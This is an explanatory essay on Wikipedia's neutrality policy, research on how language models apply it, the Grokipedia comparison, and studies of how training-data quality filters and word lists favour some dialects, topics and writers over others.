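Every day, Wikipedia's volunteers look for wording that opponents can share, often on subjects disputed far more bitterly than job titles. Their rule for this is called the neutral point of view. It was English Wikipedia's first policy, dating from February 2001, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), an article by a volunteer editor in The Signpost, the community's newspaper. By late 2025, 126 language editions had a page for the policy, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site.

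### What the policy tells editors to do

Under English Wikipedia's version of the neutral point of view policy, editors should represent the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". So they have to keep their own judgements out of the wording and decide how much space each view gets.

Editors may not state an opinion as fact. They can't write that John Doe is the best baseball player, but they can report that named experts have praised him, or give his batting average. They also may not present an undisputed fact as somebody's opinion, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round." The policy warns against verbs such as "claim", since "Jim claimed he paid for the sandwich" implies that he didn't. But it forbids no word outright, and it allows judgemental names, such as the Boston Massacre,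 if reliable sources commonly use them.

The due weight rule gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested in 2003 that, as a rough test, editors should find it easy to support a majority view from standard reference works and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. A view that almost nobody holds doesn't belong in the encyclopedia even if it is true, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. Wikipedia therefore covers flat-Earth belief in a separate article and not in the one about the Earth.

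A reliable source can still be biased. Johnson and colleagues explain that a government's statement may be one-sided and yet be an excellent source for that government's position. Editors debate sources case by case, on public noticeboards if necessary, and English Wikipedia keeps a summary of the outcomes for the sources most often disputed.

### Neutrality as a procedure

Johnson and colleagues say the policy is about "impartial summaries, not impartial content". An article about a convicted fraudster can be damning throughout and still comply, as long as its sources are damning too. The policy tells editors to attribute the values they find in their sources and give them due weight, without claiming that any sentence is free of values. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) quotes the researcher Joseph Reagle, who wrote in 2007 that Wikipedians understand neutrality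 more as a process than as an end result.

Wikipedia's rule is the best working reply to the claim that language is never neutral, because it is consistent with much of that claim. An editor can accept that everybody writes from some position and still check whether an article has left out a major published view. The procedure is close to what Labov meant by objectivity, since the result can go against the editor's own views. An editor who despises a politician may have to write a favourable paragraph because the sources are favourable.

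There is also some evidence that when editors flag an article as non-neutral, the flag helps to reduce biased language in that article but does little to train individual editors. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) cites earlier research with this finding.

The reply covers only part of the critique, though. Due weight is about views, while Woolard's idea of anonymity is about whose way of speaking sounds as if it had no view. "Wikipedia's voice", the policy's term for plain statements that an article makes without attributing them to anyone, is very nearly a voice from nowhere. Editors have strict rules about what they may say in that voice, but the neutrality policy doesn't address whose English they use for it.

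Wikipedians do not always keep to the modest version either. Johnson and colleagues call objectivity an abstract and unattainable ideal, but eight months later Risker presented a draft global standard under which articles "are expected to be impartial and objective".

### What editors change when they neutralise a sentence

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so researchers can study what editors do when they think they are removing bias. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, collected the histories of 7,464 articles whose neutrality had been disputed by editors. They kept short changes with an editor's comment containing "POV" or "NPOV", the site's abbreviations for point of view and neutral point of view. That left about 16,800 pairs of before-and-after wordings.

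In a sample of 100 of these edits, they found framing bias in 57 and epistemological bias in 43. Framing bias comes from openly one-sided words, while epistemological bias comes from words that subtly make a statement seem more or less believable.

| Kind of bias | Class of word | Edits in 100 | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | One-sided terms | 38 | Israeli forces "liberated" → "captured" the eastern half of Jerusalem |
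| Framing | Subjective intensifiers | 19 | "fantastic" → "accurate" reproductions |
| Epistemological | Words that imply a further claim | 25 | he "murdered" → "killed" three policemen |
| Epistemological | Verbs of asserting | 11 | he "claimed" → "stated" |
| Epistemological | Hedges | 4 | a "possibly higher" → "higher" standard of living |
| Epistemological | Factive verbs, which take what follows as true | 3 | research "revealed" → "indicated" |

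An invented sentence illustrates both corrections: "The mayor admitted that the disastrous rent law had driven landlords out of the city." The framing problem is "disastrous", which is the writer's verdict, and an editor can delete it.

"Admitted" is harder to judge, because an editor can't tell from the sentence alone whether the word is biased. People admit things that are true and usually embarrassing, so the verb implies that the law did drive landlords out. If economists disagree about why the landlords left, the editor should write that the mayor "said" so. But if the reliable sources all agree that the law was the cause, "said" becomes the biased choice, because it casts doubt on an accepted fact. The editor should then drop the mayor and write "The rent law drove landlords out of the city", with a citation. Recasens and colleagues make the same point about factive verbs, which are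 unbiased when reliable sources accept the statement and biased when only one side does.

An article can also fail to give its sources due weight. If four studies found that the law had no effect and the article quotes only the mayor, the sentence misleads readers even if the editor chose its verb carefully.

Recasens and colleagues also tested how easily people notice such words. They took 230 sentences in which an editor had corrected a single word and asked ten crowd workers to find it in each. Individuals picked the right word 30% of the time, and the most popular answer was right for 37% of sentences. The researchers' program, which scored each word on features such as its part of speech, its neighbours and whether it appeared in lists of hedges and loaded terms, was right for 34%. Choosing words from Wikipedia's published list of expressions to avoid was right 10% of the time, and guessing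 at random was right 2% of the time.

The list did badly because much of the bias depended on the topic. One sentence began "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology". Both the people and the program chose "eschew", but the editor had replaced "orthodox", presumably because using it favors the churches that consider the others heretical. These scores may understate what people can do, since the correct answer was whichever word one editor had changed. One worker complained that some of the biases "seemed very slight if existent at all".

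### How language models apply the rule

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models could apply the policy. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium 300 passages, half of which editors had flagged as biased and half of which were corrected versions. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying the text of the policy or ten worked examples did not significantly change accuracy. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the passages as biased, while Mistral-Medium labelled too many as neutral. GPT-4 flagged a passage reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite", although the writer had attributed the insult to the advertisement, as the policy requires.

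These scores are weaker evidence against the models than they look, because each label came from a single editor and the models saw neither the rest of the article nor its sources. A careful person given only the sentence about the mayor would also have had to guess.

The models did better at rewriting. GPT-4 revised 200 flagged passages under four sets of instructions. On average, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but editors had removed only 37% of the words that it removed. Editors changed about four words per passage, mostly by deleting, while GPT-4 changed about fourteen and added more than it deleted. For example, in the phrase "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", a human editor simply cut "noted". One of GPT-4's versions replaced it with a statement that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which was no more neutral.

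When 147 American crowd workers compared unlabelled rewrites, they still chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's many corrections of grammar and style influenced both answers. If so, readers were partly mistaking polished standard prose for neutral prose, as the theory of standard language ideology would predict. The experiment can't confirm this, because GPT-4 sometimes applied the policy better than the editor had. For example, where a passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions, the editor wrote "treats" and GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat".

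The study appeared at a conference in May 2026, when its models were badly out of date, as Bayer and Bri (2026) point out in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, ran a newer test on 107 sentences from disputes on the English neutrality noticeboard. DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, fixed 32.7% of the violations when given no rules, 63.5% when given the whole policy as separate rules, and 68.2% when given only the rules that an earlier step had picked out as applicable. A smaller model went from 6.5% to 64.5%.

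The policy's text helped these models a great deal, at least with rewriting. This isn't a replication, since the sentences and task were different and another language model did most of the scoring. But it undercuts any general conclusion that models can't use a written neutrality rule. Even the strongest method left almost a third of the violations in place.

English Wikipedia has banned contributors from adding AI-generated text that nobody has reviewed. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that such text often breaks the neutrality policy by sounding too positive or promotional. Flattering "peacock" words also appeared in 56% of newer volunteers' additions, according to an October 2024 analysis reported on Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check*. Editors reverted 22% of the additions with such words, compared with an implied 15% of the rest. The Foundation has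 built software called Tone Check that prompts newcomers to reconsider such wording before they publish.

### The bias of who publishes and who edits

Critics of the policy worry more about due weight than about the rules on wording. Articles that represent views in proportion to published sources will reproduce any flaws in the published record. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research that blames bias on the narrow range of people who edit Wikipedia, predominantly Western, young, white and male, and on sources written by similar people.

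The Istrian language that outsiders call Istro-Romanian shows how this can happen even if no editor is prejudiced. The policy favours the name that English-language sources commonly use, and few people who write those sources are likely to speak the language. Similarly, if most news reports repeat a police department's phrase, an editor who summarises them faithfully may repeat it too.

Conservative critics make the same kind of argument about different people. In 2025 Elon Musk said that because Wikipedia accepts "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source, it becomes an extension of that propaganda. A 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that articles tended to describe public figures on the right somewhat more negatively than those on the left. The finding doesn't prove that editors broke their rule, since the policy allows a negative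 article when the sources are negative. That defense doesn't answer Musk, though, because his complaint is about the sources.

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, objects to proportionality. He quotes his January 2002 draft of the policy, which said that articles should "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never imply that one of them is correct. Giving the majority view most of the space does hint that it is correct, so he has identified a real change in the policy. But his version would still need some way to decide which disputes are serious enough to include, because otherwise the article on the Earth could not say that it is round.

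Defenders reply that the rule is public and that anyone can cite it to challenge an article. Readers can look up who changed a sentence and what reason they gave, then take their objection to a noticeboard. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that bias in articles on American politics declined steadily over English Wikipedia's first ten years. Editors can also revise the policy itself, as they have done since Sanger's draft. Few newspapers offer comparable options to readers who object to a phrase like "officer-involved shooting".

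This is a good answer to people whose published views an article has ignored or distorted, but a poor one for people whose views nobody has published, because they can't win an argument on Wikipedia without a source to cite. It also depends on enough editors disagreeing with one another. Bayer and Bri list a 2025 article by Viktorija Car and Dijana Šobota about the Croatian Wikipedia, where right-wing administrators distorted historical entries and used the neutrality and sourcing policies to suppress dissent.

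### A global standard and its critics

In March 2025, the Foundation responded to the growing pressure on Wikipedia by announcing a working group on common standards for neutrality. In a statement carried by The Signpost (2025), it referred to rising threats to neutrality around the world and growing regulation. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB (2025) reported in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* that the consequences for each project's independence were unclear.

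The result, in June 2026, was a draft of a few short paragraphs that any language edition could adopt. Risker writes that small Wikipedias had asked for one because they had neither the time nor the experience to write their own policy, and English Wikipedia's was too long to translate. Under the draft, neutrality is "not negotiable" and no consensus of editors can override it. An editor called ToBeFree replied that "there is no neutral point of view", and that what editors call consensus often ends up as a vote, which a global text can't prevent. The Croatian case supports that objection. Still, a short common standard might give a minority on a captured Wikipedia something to appeal to.

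UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), an article from an Australian university, makes a different complaint, that the Foundation's guidance tells researchers both how to study neutrality and how to interpret what they find. Some of the advice is sound, such as the warning that a negative article isn't necessarily a biased one. But Wikipedia's defenders rely on the policy being open to challenge, and that is in some tension with the Foundation advising outsiders on how to assess it, though researchers are free to ignore the advice.

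### Grokipedia

Musk's company xAI launched an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, writes all the articles. The company presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, at a time when the US government was also demanding ideologically neutral AI.

Vlahos and colleagues compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four language models, Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. Overall, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia's articles indicated bias, compared with 29.7% for Wikipedia's. Like the other models, Grok rated more of Grokipedia's articles as biased, but by a small margin (34% to 30%).

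Grokipedia's articles tended to be more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were somewhat more favorable to those from parties that support LGBT equality. Ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

Claude rated 25% of all the articles as neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% as neutral, so the ranking of the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. Vlahos and colleagues also hadn't checked the ratings against human judgement.

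The audit may favour Wikipedia for another reason. Grokipedia doesn't define neutrality, so the researchers based their instructions to the models on Wikipedia's definition. When they repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without any definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The definition therefore seems to have had little effect, but language models learn from Wikipedia, which developers have long treated as a model of good text. The models may already have learned its idea of neutrality in training. They also rated each article on its own, without a survey of the published sources, so they could judge its tone much better than whether it gave each view due weight.

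Grokipedia's lack of a definition of neutrality would be a disadvantage even if the audit were wrong about the amount of bias. A reader who thinks a Wikipedia article is slanted can point to the rule it breaks, while a reader with the same complaint about a Grokipedia article has no stated standard of neutrality to cite.

### The article on Gaza

A draft column for The Signpost uses English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" to explain how the neutrality policy works, because the article has attracted so much press coverage. Its title states something that Israel's government denies. Editors who defend the title can cite the policy's acceptance of judgemental names that reliable sources commonly use, and its rule against presenting an established fact as an opinion. Their opponents can cite the rule against stating seriously contested assertions as facts. Both sides are quoting the policy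 correctly, but they disagree about how much weight a government's denial should have against the conclusions of scholars and human rights organisations, and no choice of wording will settle that disagreement.

In June 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger. The Signpost (2026) reported that the ban was for canvassing, which on Wikipedia means recruiting people to sway a discussion. The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) reported that he was blocked after demanding neutrality in articles about Israel and Gaza, under a headline about a monster that had risen against its creator. Both accounts could be accurate, since someone can campaign for neutrality using methods the site forbids.

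Critics of the existing articles worry about organised editing too. An opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post, *A Wikipedia editor helped keep the site pro-Palestinian*, argues that Wikipedia's authority depends on readers believing that its pages reflect independent contributions, and questions whether the pages on this subject do. The policy offers little protection against organised groups on either side, because even though it doesn't allow consensus to override neutrality, the editors who join a discussion decide what neutrality requires.

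## Which web text is good enough: the GPT-3 quality filter

Developers of language models have used Wikipedia as a sample of good writing when choosing which other web pages to keep. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI cut this text from 45 terabytes, compressed, to 570 gigabytes by filtering it and removing duplicates.

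Some of that loss is easy to defend. The web is full of repeated privacy policies, stray computer code and pornography, and few people would want a model to imitate them. But nobody could read 45 terabytes, so OpenAI wrote a program to score the pages.

### How the filter scores a page

OpenAI did not release the filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They gathered 240 million words of text as good examples, a third each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Another 240 million words, from random Common Crawl pages, served as bad examples. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using a statistical method called logistic regression.

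The method gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The weight is positive if the word points towards the good examples and negative if it points towards the random pages. To score a new document, the program multiplies each word's count *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the results along with a constant *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

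The score estimates the probability that the document came from the good set. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. The rebuilt filter sorted 92% of new documents correctly.

The filter measures how closely a document resembles the good examples, not whether it is true, clear or useful. Those examples came from a fairly narrow group of writers. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supplied the most.

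Gururangan and colleagues say the filter therefore encodes a language ideology. That can be true even if the engineers had no opinion about whose writing deserves to be included.

### A test on school newspapers

Web pages rarely include information about their authors, so it is hard to find out whose writing a filter favours. US high school newspapers are an exception, because researchers can match each school to official statistics about its area. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools, and scored every one. A profile of a graduating senior who advised younger students to "turn in your dang work" scored 0.001, while a report on the footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike scored 0.99.

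For the 968 schools with suitable records, the researchers used a regression to estimate how a school's average score was related to its characteristics and surroundings. Scores were higher for larger schools, for public schools, and for schools in areas that were more urban, wealthier and better educated. Two invented public schools, each with sixteen students per teacher, show how these effects add up.

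| | City school | Rural school | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| County residents in rural areas | 0% | 100% | 0.069 |
| Local adults with a degree | 60% | 15% | 0.45 × 0.059 = 0.027 |
| Median local home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3 doublings × 0.010 = 0.030 |
| Number of students | 2,400 | 300 | 3 doublings × 0.006 = 0.018 |
| Total | | | 0.144 |

The regression predicts an average score of about 0.36 for the city school and 0.22 for the rural one.

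### What the gap does to a page's chances

OpenAI did not use a simple cut-off. According to the appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company's paper on GPT-3, the program drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The function that OpenAI used returns a number above *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−α, and OpenAI set α to 9. A page with score *s* therefore survived with probability

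*p*(keep) = (2 − *s*)^−9

The filter always kept a page that scored 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42% if it scored 0.9, 2.6% if it scored 0.5, and 0.2% if it scored 0. OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also a few that looked unlike its examples.

Under this rule, the city article, which scores 0.36, has a 1.2% chance of being kept, and an article that scores 0.22 has a 0.6% chance. The city article is about twice as likely to be kept, though the filter would almost certainly discard both.

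This calculation assumes that every article gets its school's average score, but few do. Suppose instead that every article at both schools scores either 0.9 or 0.05. To reach the same averages, about 36% of the city school's articles and 20% of the rural school's must score 0.9. The filter would then keep about 16% of the city school's articles and 9% of the rural school's. The city school's rate is still nearly twice the rural school's, but both rates are far higher than in the previous calculation, because the minority of articles that read like professional news make up almost everything the filter keeps.

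The strictness of the rule matters as much as the scores. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, used the same rule with α set to 3 and kept 24% of its web pages. It would have kept 6% with α set to 9. At 3, the city school's article, which scores 0.36, has a 23% chance of being kept, and the article that scores 0.22 has an 18% chance. The more lenient filter therefore makes the city school's article about a quarter more likely to be kept than the other, instead of twice as likely.

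### How much weight the newspaper study can bear

Each effect in the study is modest. The gap of 0.14 appears only with extreme values on all four measures. The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools' average scores, so most of the difference between newspapers' scores comes from factors the researchers did not measure.

The effects are also hard to separate. When Gururangan and colleagues added the local Republican vote in 2016, the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant, because all three are correlated. In another version of the analysis, the percentages of Black and Hispanic students made no statistically significant difference. The sample is also limited to schools that used one website template, and the poorest schools may have had no online newspaper.

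*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites the study for the claim that such filters "tend to favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas". The claim is accurate about averages, but it does not mean that the filter sorts teenagers by their parents' income.

Nobody has shown that the gap changed how GPT-3 behaved, either. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which language systems handled minority dialects badly, but that problem could have many other causes.

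### Subject matter or style?

The study also does not establish why the city newspapers scored higher. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, subject mattered far more than any feature of the schools. After adjusting for length and pronouns, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 0.25 higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 0.05 lower.

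The comparison of schools did not adjust for topic. If city students write more about national politics and rural students write more about the school dance, the difference in topics alone could produce the gap. Rural students' work would still be less likely to reach the model, but because of what they wrote about, not their English.

Gururangan and colleagues found the same dependence on subject when they scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did. The filter's scores correlated with those marks at only 0.12. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 0.04.

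The researchers also scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference in the scores. One article, which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people, scored 0.93. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than even fan fiction.

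The comparisons suggest that "quality" is a poor name for what the filter measures, which is closer to resemblance to news reports and encyclopedia entries. They don't prove that the filter failed at its job, since OpenAI could fairly reply that it never meant the filter to detect truth or literary merit.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined a much wider range of writers. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners described themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, jobs and locations. They then ran ten filters that developers had used, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, on another page from each site.

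In one test, the researchers kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, so a filter unaffected by occupation would have kept about 10% of the pages from each occupation. The GPT-3 filter kept 38% of the pages by people who called themselves correspondents. When the researchers instead removed the 10% of pages with the lowest scores, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Among the quality filters, many topics had a stronger effect than where the pages' owners lived or whether they were individuals.

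Two findings in *AboutMe* go against what a critic would expect. The filters generally favoured individuals over organisations, even on the same topic. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can pay for editing. They also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its scores.

Where people lived mattered more for language filters, which decide whether a page is in English. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with other languages, while others were in English but full of local names that the filter misread. A language filter can therefore remove an English page written in Seoul before any quality filter runs.

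### Filters that look for educational value

Many developers have since replaced OpenAI's method with one that uses a language model to judge which text is good. The best-known result is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. Its makers used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 450,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller program to predict the ratings. They kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of the original text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that uses the collection.

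In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects the scores of three such filters when the subject stays the same. They prompted a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions. The FineWeb-Edu filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two filters' averages rose by more. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. FineWeb-Edu scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

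This is better evidence of a preference for a style than the newspaper study offers, because the subject stayed the same. A rewrite can also organise a page better and make it easier to learn from, in which case some of the higher score is deserved. But human raters who used the same instructions as Llama scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower, which suggests that Llama's scores were too high. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most with rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages.

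### The list of forbidden words

Google's C4 corpus, built from a single month of Common Crawl, used a much cruder filter that discarded every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting embarrassing phrases. It includes "sex", so the filter removed pages about sex education along with pornography.

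Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without the word-list rule. They used a program trained on tweets from places with known populations to estimate which dialect of American English each page most resembled. The rule removed 42% of the pages that the program classed as African American English (AAE) and 32% of those it associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6.2% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

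The list was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that contained "lesbian" or "gay", and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was material that the list's users wanted to avoid, so the rule had some basis, but it also discarded acceptable pages. Only 31% of all the removed pages were in largely sexual categories, while others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

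The 42% figure needs more caution than it usually gets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect program on C4 and asked three native speakers of AAE to check a sample of its results. Even among pages that the program rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, the speakers found features of AAE in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rap artists' names. The word list probably did remove real AAE at a high rate, since the grammatical features that Deas and colleagues counted all became rarer, but nobody knows whether that rate was 42%.

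Their readers also found that much of the AAE left in C4 was a poor guide to how people speak. They thought 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have been written by a human, and others came from companies' social media accounts, one of which told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Between 12% and 15% of the pages classed as AAE overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Switching off the word list would recover some genuine AAE writing, along with more lyrics and imitations.

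When Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters on web pages, 13 gave lower scores to AAE than to what they call White Mainstream English. The researchers identified AAE with the same unreliable program, so this result is also approximate. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which suggests that a preference for Wikipedia does not necessarily work against AAE. The researchers do not explain this. In FineWeb-Edu, AAE made up 0.0009% of pages, about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb-Edu's source collection.

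### Other audits of who goes missing

Researchers have recently begun to study who is mentioned in the text that filters remove, as well as who wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, it and similar filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, so part of the difference reflects the list's purpose.

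Filters modelled on GPT-3's had the opposite effect. The filter that used Reddit-linked pages as its good examples removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. So a developer cannot assume that different filters have the same bias, or that adding a second filter will leave the balance unchanged.

These quality filters also did little to remove abusive text. About 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as toxic passed the Wikipedia-based quality filter, compared with 85% of all sentences. A developer who wants less abusive text needs a separate filter for it, and those filters are trained on human labels that have their own biases.

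*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure how much writing about transgender people the list removes from the web.

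Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The filters would probably have done better on a random sample, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Dodge and colleagues advised developers in 2021 to stop using word lists altogether. Some have moved to narrower rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, describes removing pages whose web addresses contain banned words or parts of words, which should spare most articles that only use such a word in their text. Others have kept their lists and corrected them. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a list that had matched strings inside harmless words, including *zabūn*, "customer". The developers had to read what the filter had removed to fix the error, but they didn't have to decide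 what neutral Arabic is. The fix recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents that the list had removed.

### The engineers' reply: filtered text makes better models

An engineer can accept nearly all of this and still filter, because the goal is a model that works. OpenAI said its rule improved GPT-3's predictions on a range of text from outside its training data. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, filters its text while acknowledging that its selection criteria, like those others use, are "inherently ideological".

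This defence is serious, because a corpus full of repeated privacy policies would serve rural students no better than urban ones. If filtering makes a model more accurate for everyone, the people whose pages it excludes may gain more than they lose. Some may not mind being excluded, since writers sometimes prefer to keep their work out of training data, as Lucy and colleagues point out.

Studies of educational filters partly support the engineers. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared small models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a less selective collection. Models with 240 million parameters were 5 percentage points more accurate on questions about whether one sentence follows from another when they were trained on the educational text. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a newer educational filter that did better than FineWeb-Edu in a series of single training runs.

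The same studies give reasons not to filter as hard as possible. In *The Magic Correlations*, the small model became more accurate but much worse calibrated, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The measure of calibration fell from 0.68 to −0.12, although the effect depended heavily on the model's size and did not appear on science questions. In *Edu-QuRating*, the best results on general tasks came from mixing the educational pages with good-quality ordinary web text.

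*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested GPT-3's rule directly, at several levels of strictness. Gururangan et al. and Lucy et al. both report its finding that filtering too aggressively made the models worse at other tasks. Every model received 40 gigabytes of text, so the decline can't have come from having less of it.

Filters can also fail when developers apply them to another language. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), one Arabic filter produced a slightly worse model than no filtering did, while a filter trained on several languages gave the best results for Chinese. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, presumably because they had seen less of it.

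A harder problem for the engineers' defence is how they measure performance. Many standard tests consist of exam questions or video captions, and Deas and colleagues point out that these are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter that selects textbook prose should help a model pass exams, but the exams will not show whether the same filter makes the model worse at understanding a Black teenager's message.

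*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes this logic further. Its method ranks web pages by their similarity to the questions in chosen tests and keeps the top 10%. Models trained on the selected pages do better on those tests. A good score is therefore evidence that the corpus suits the test, but a developer still has to show that the test suits the people who will use the model.

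The engineers can also reply that speakers of AAE sit exams too, and Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots to write in mainstream English. But these users may still want the model to understand them when they write in AAE, and a corpus can contain too little AAE for that even if nobody wants the model to write in it.

### Is there such a thing as a general-purpose corpus?

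Gururangan and colleagues conclude that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". They argue that developers must select text, since nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have ever written, and that any selection favours some idea of good language. Relying on a different authority only replaces one such idea with another. Pulitzer juries have given 84% of their prizes to white authors, and language examiners have their own notions of speaking well. The right text therefore depends on what the model is for, and developers should say what they selected and why.

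The strongest objection is that "general-purpose" never meant neutral. A general-purpose tool can do many jobs without doing all of them well. Models trained on filtered web text write computer code, summarise contracts and translate recipes, so their corpora have served many purposes. Some choices also improve a corpus for practically everyone, such as removing thousands of duplicate copies of a privacy policy.

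That objection applies only to the claim that no corpus can be broadly useful. The argument supports a narrower claim, that no single ranking of web pages is best for every use. Performance research also suggests this, since a selection that improves results on one set of tests can worsen them on another, and the best mixture changes with the language and the task.

A developer therefore has to judge "quality" source by source. The Jais 3 team first applied one quality filter to everything, then read samples of what the filter had rejected. The rejected text was overwhelmingly valid and included classical Arabic, dictionary entries and Arabic written in Latin letters. The team then replaced the single standard with a separate setting for each source.

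## Judging a speaker by dialect: from telephone calls to language models

A quality filter scores a page without information about its author, but people who hear or read a language variety usually also form an opinion of the speaker. In the late 1950s, psychologists developed a way to measure those opinions, and researchers now use the same method on language models.

In a matched-guise test, judges get the same content in two language varieties and rate the speaker of each. Wallace Lambert and three colleagues pioneered the method in Montreal. They recorded bilingual men who each read a text once in French and once in English, then played the recordings to 130 young Montrealers, who believed that every voice belonged to a different person. The listeners rated the voices for traits such as intelligence, dependability and kindness. If they rated the same man as more intelligent in English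 than in French, the difference presumably came from their view of the two languages and their speakers.

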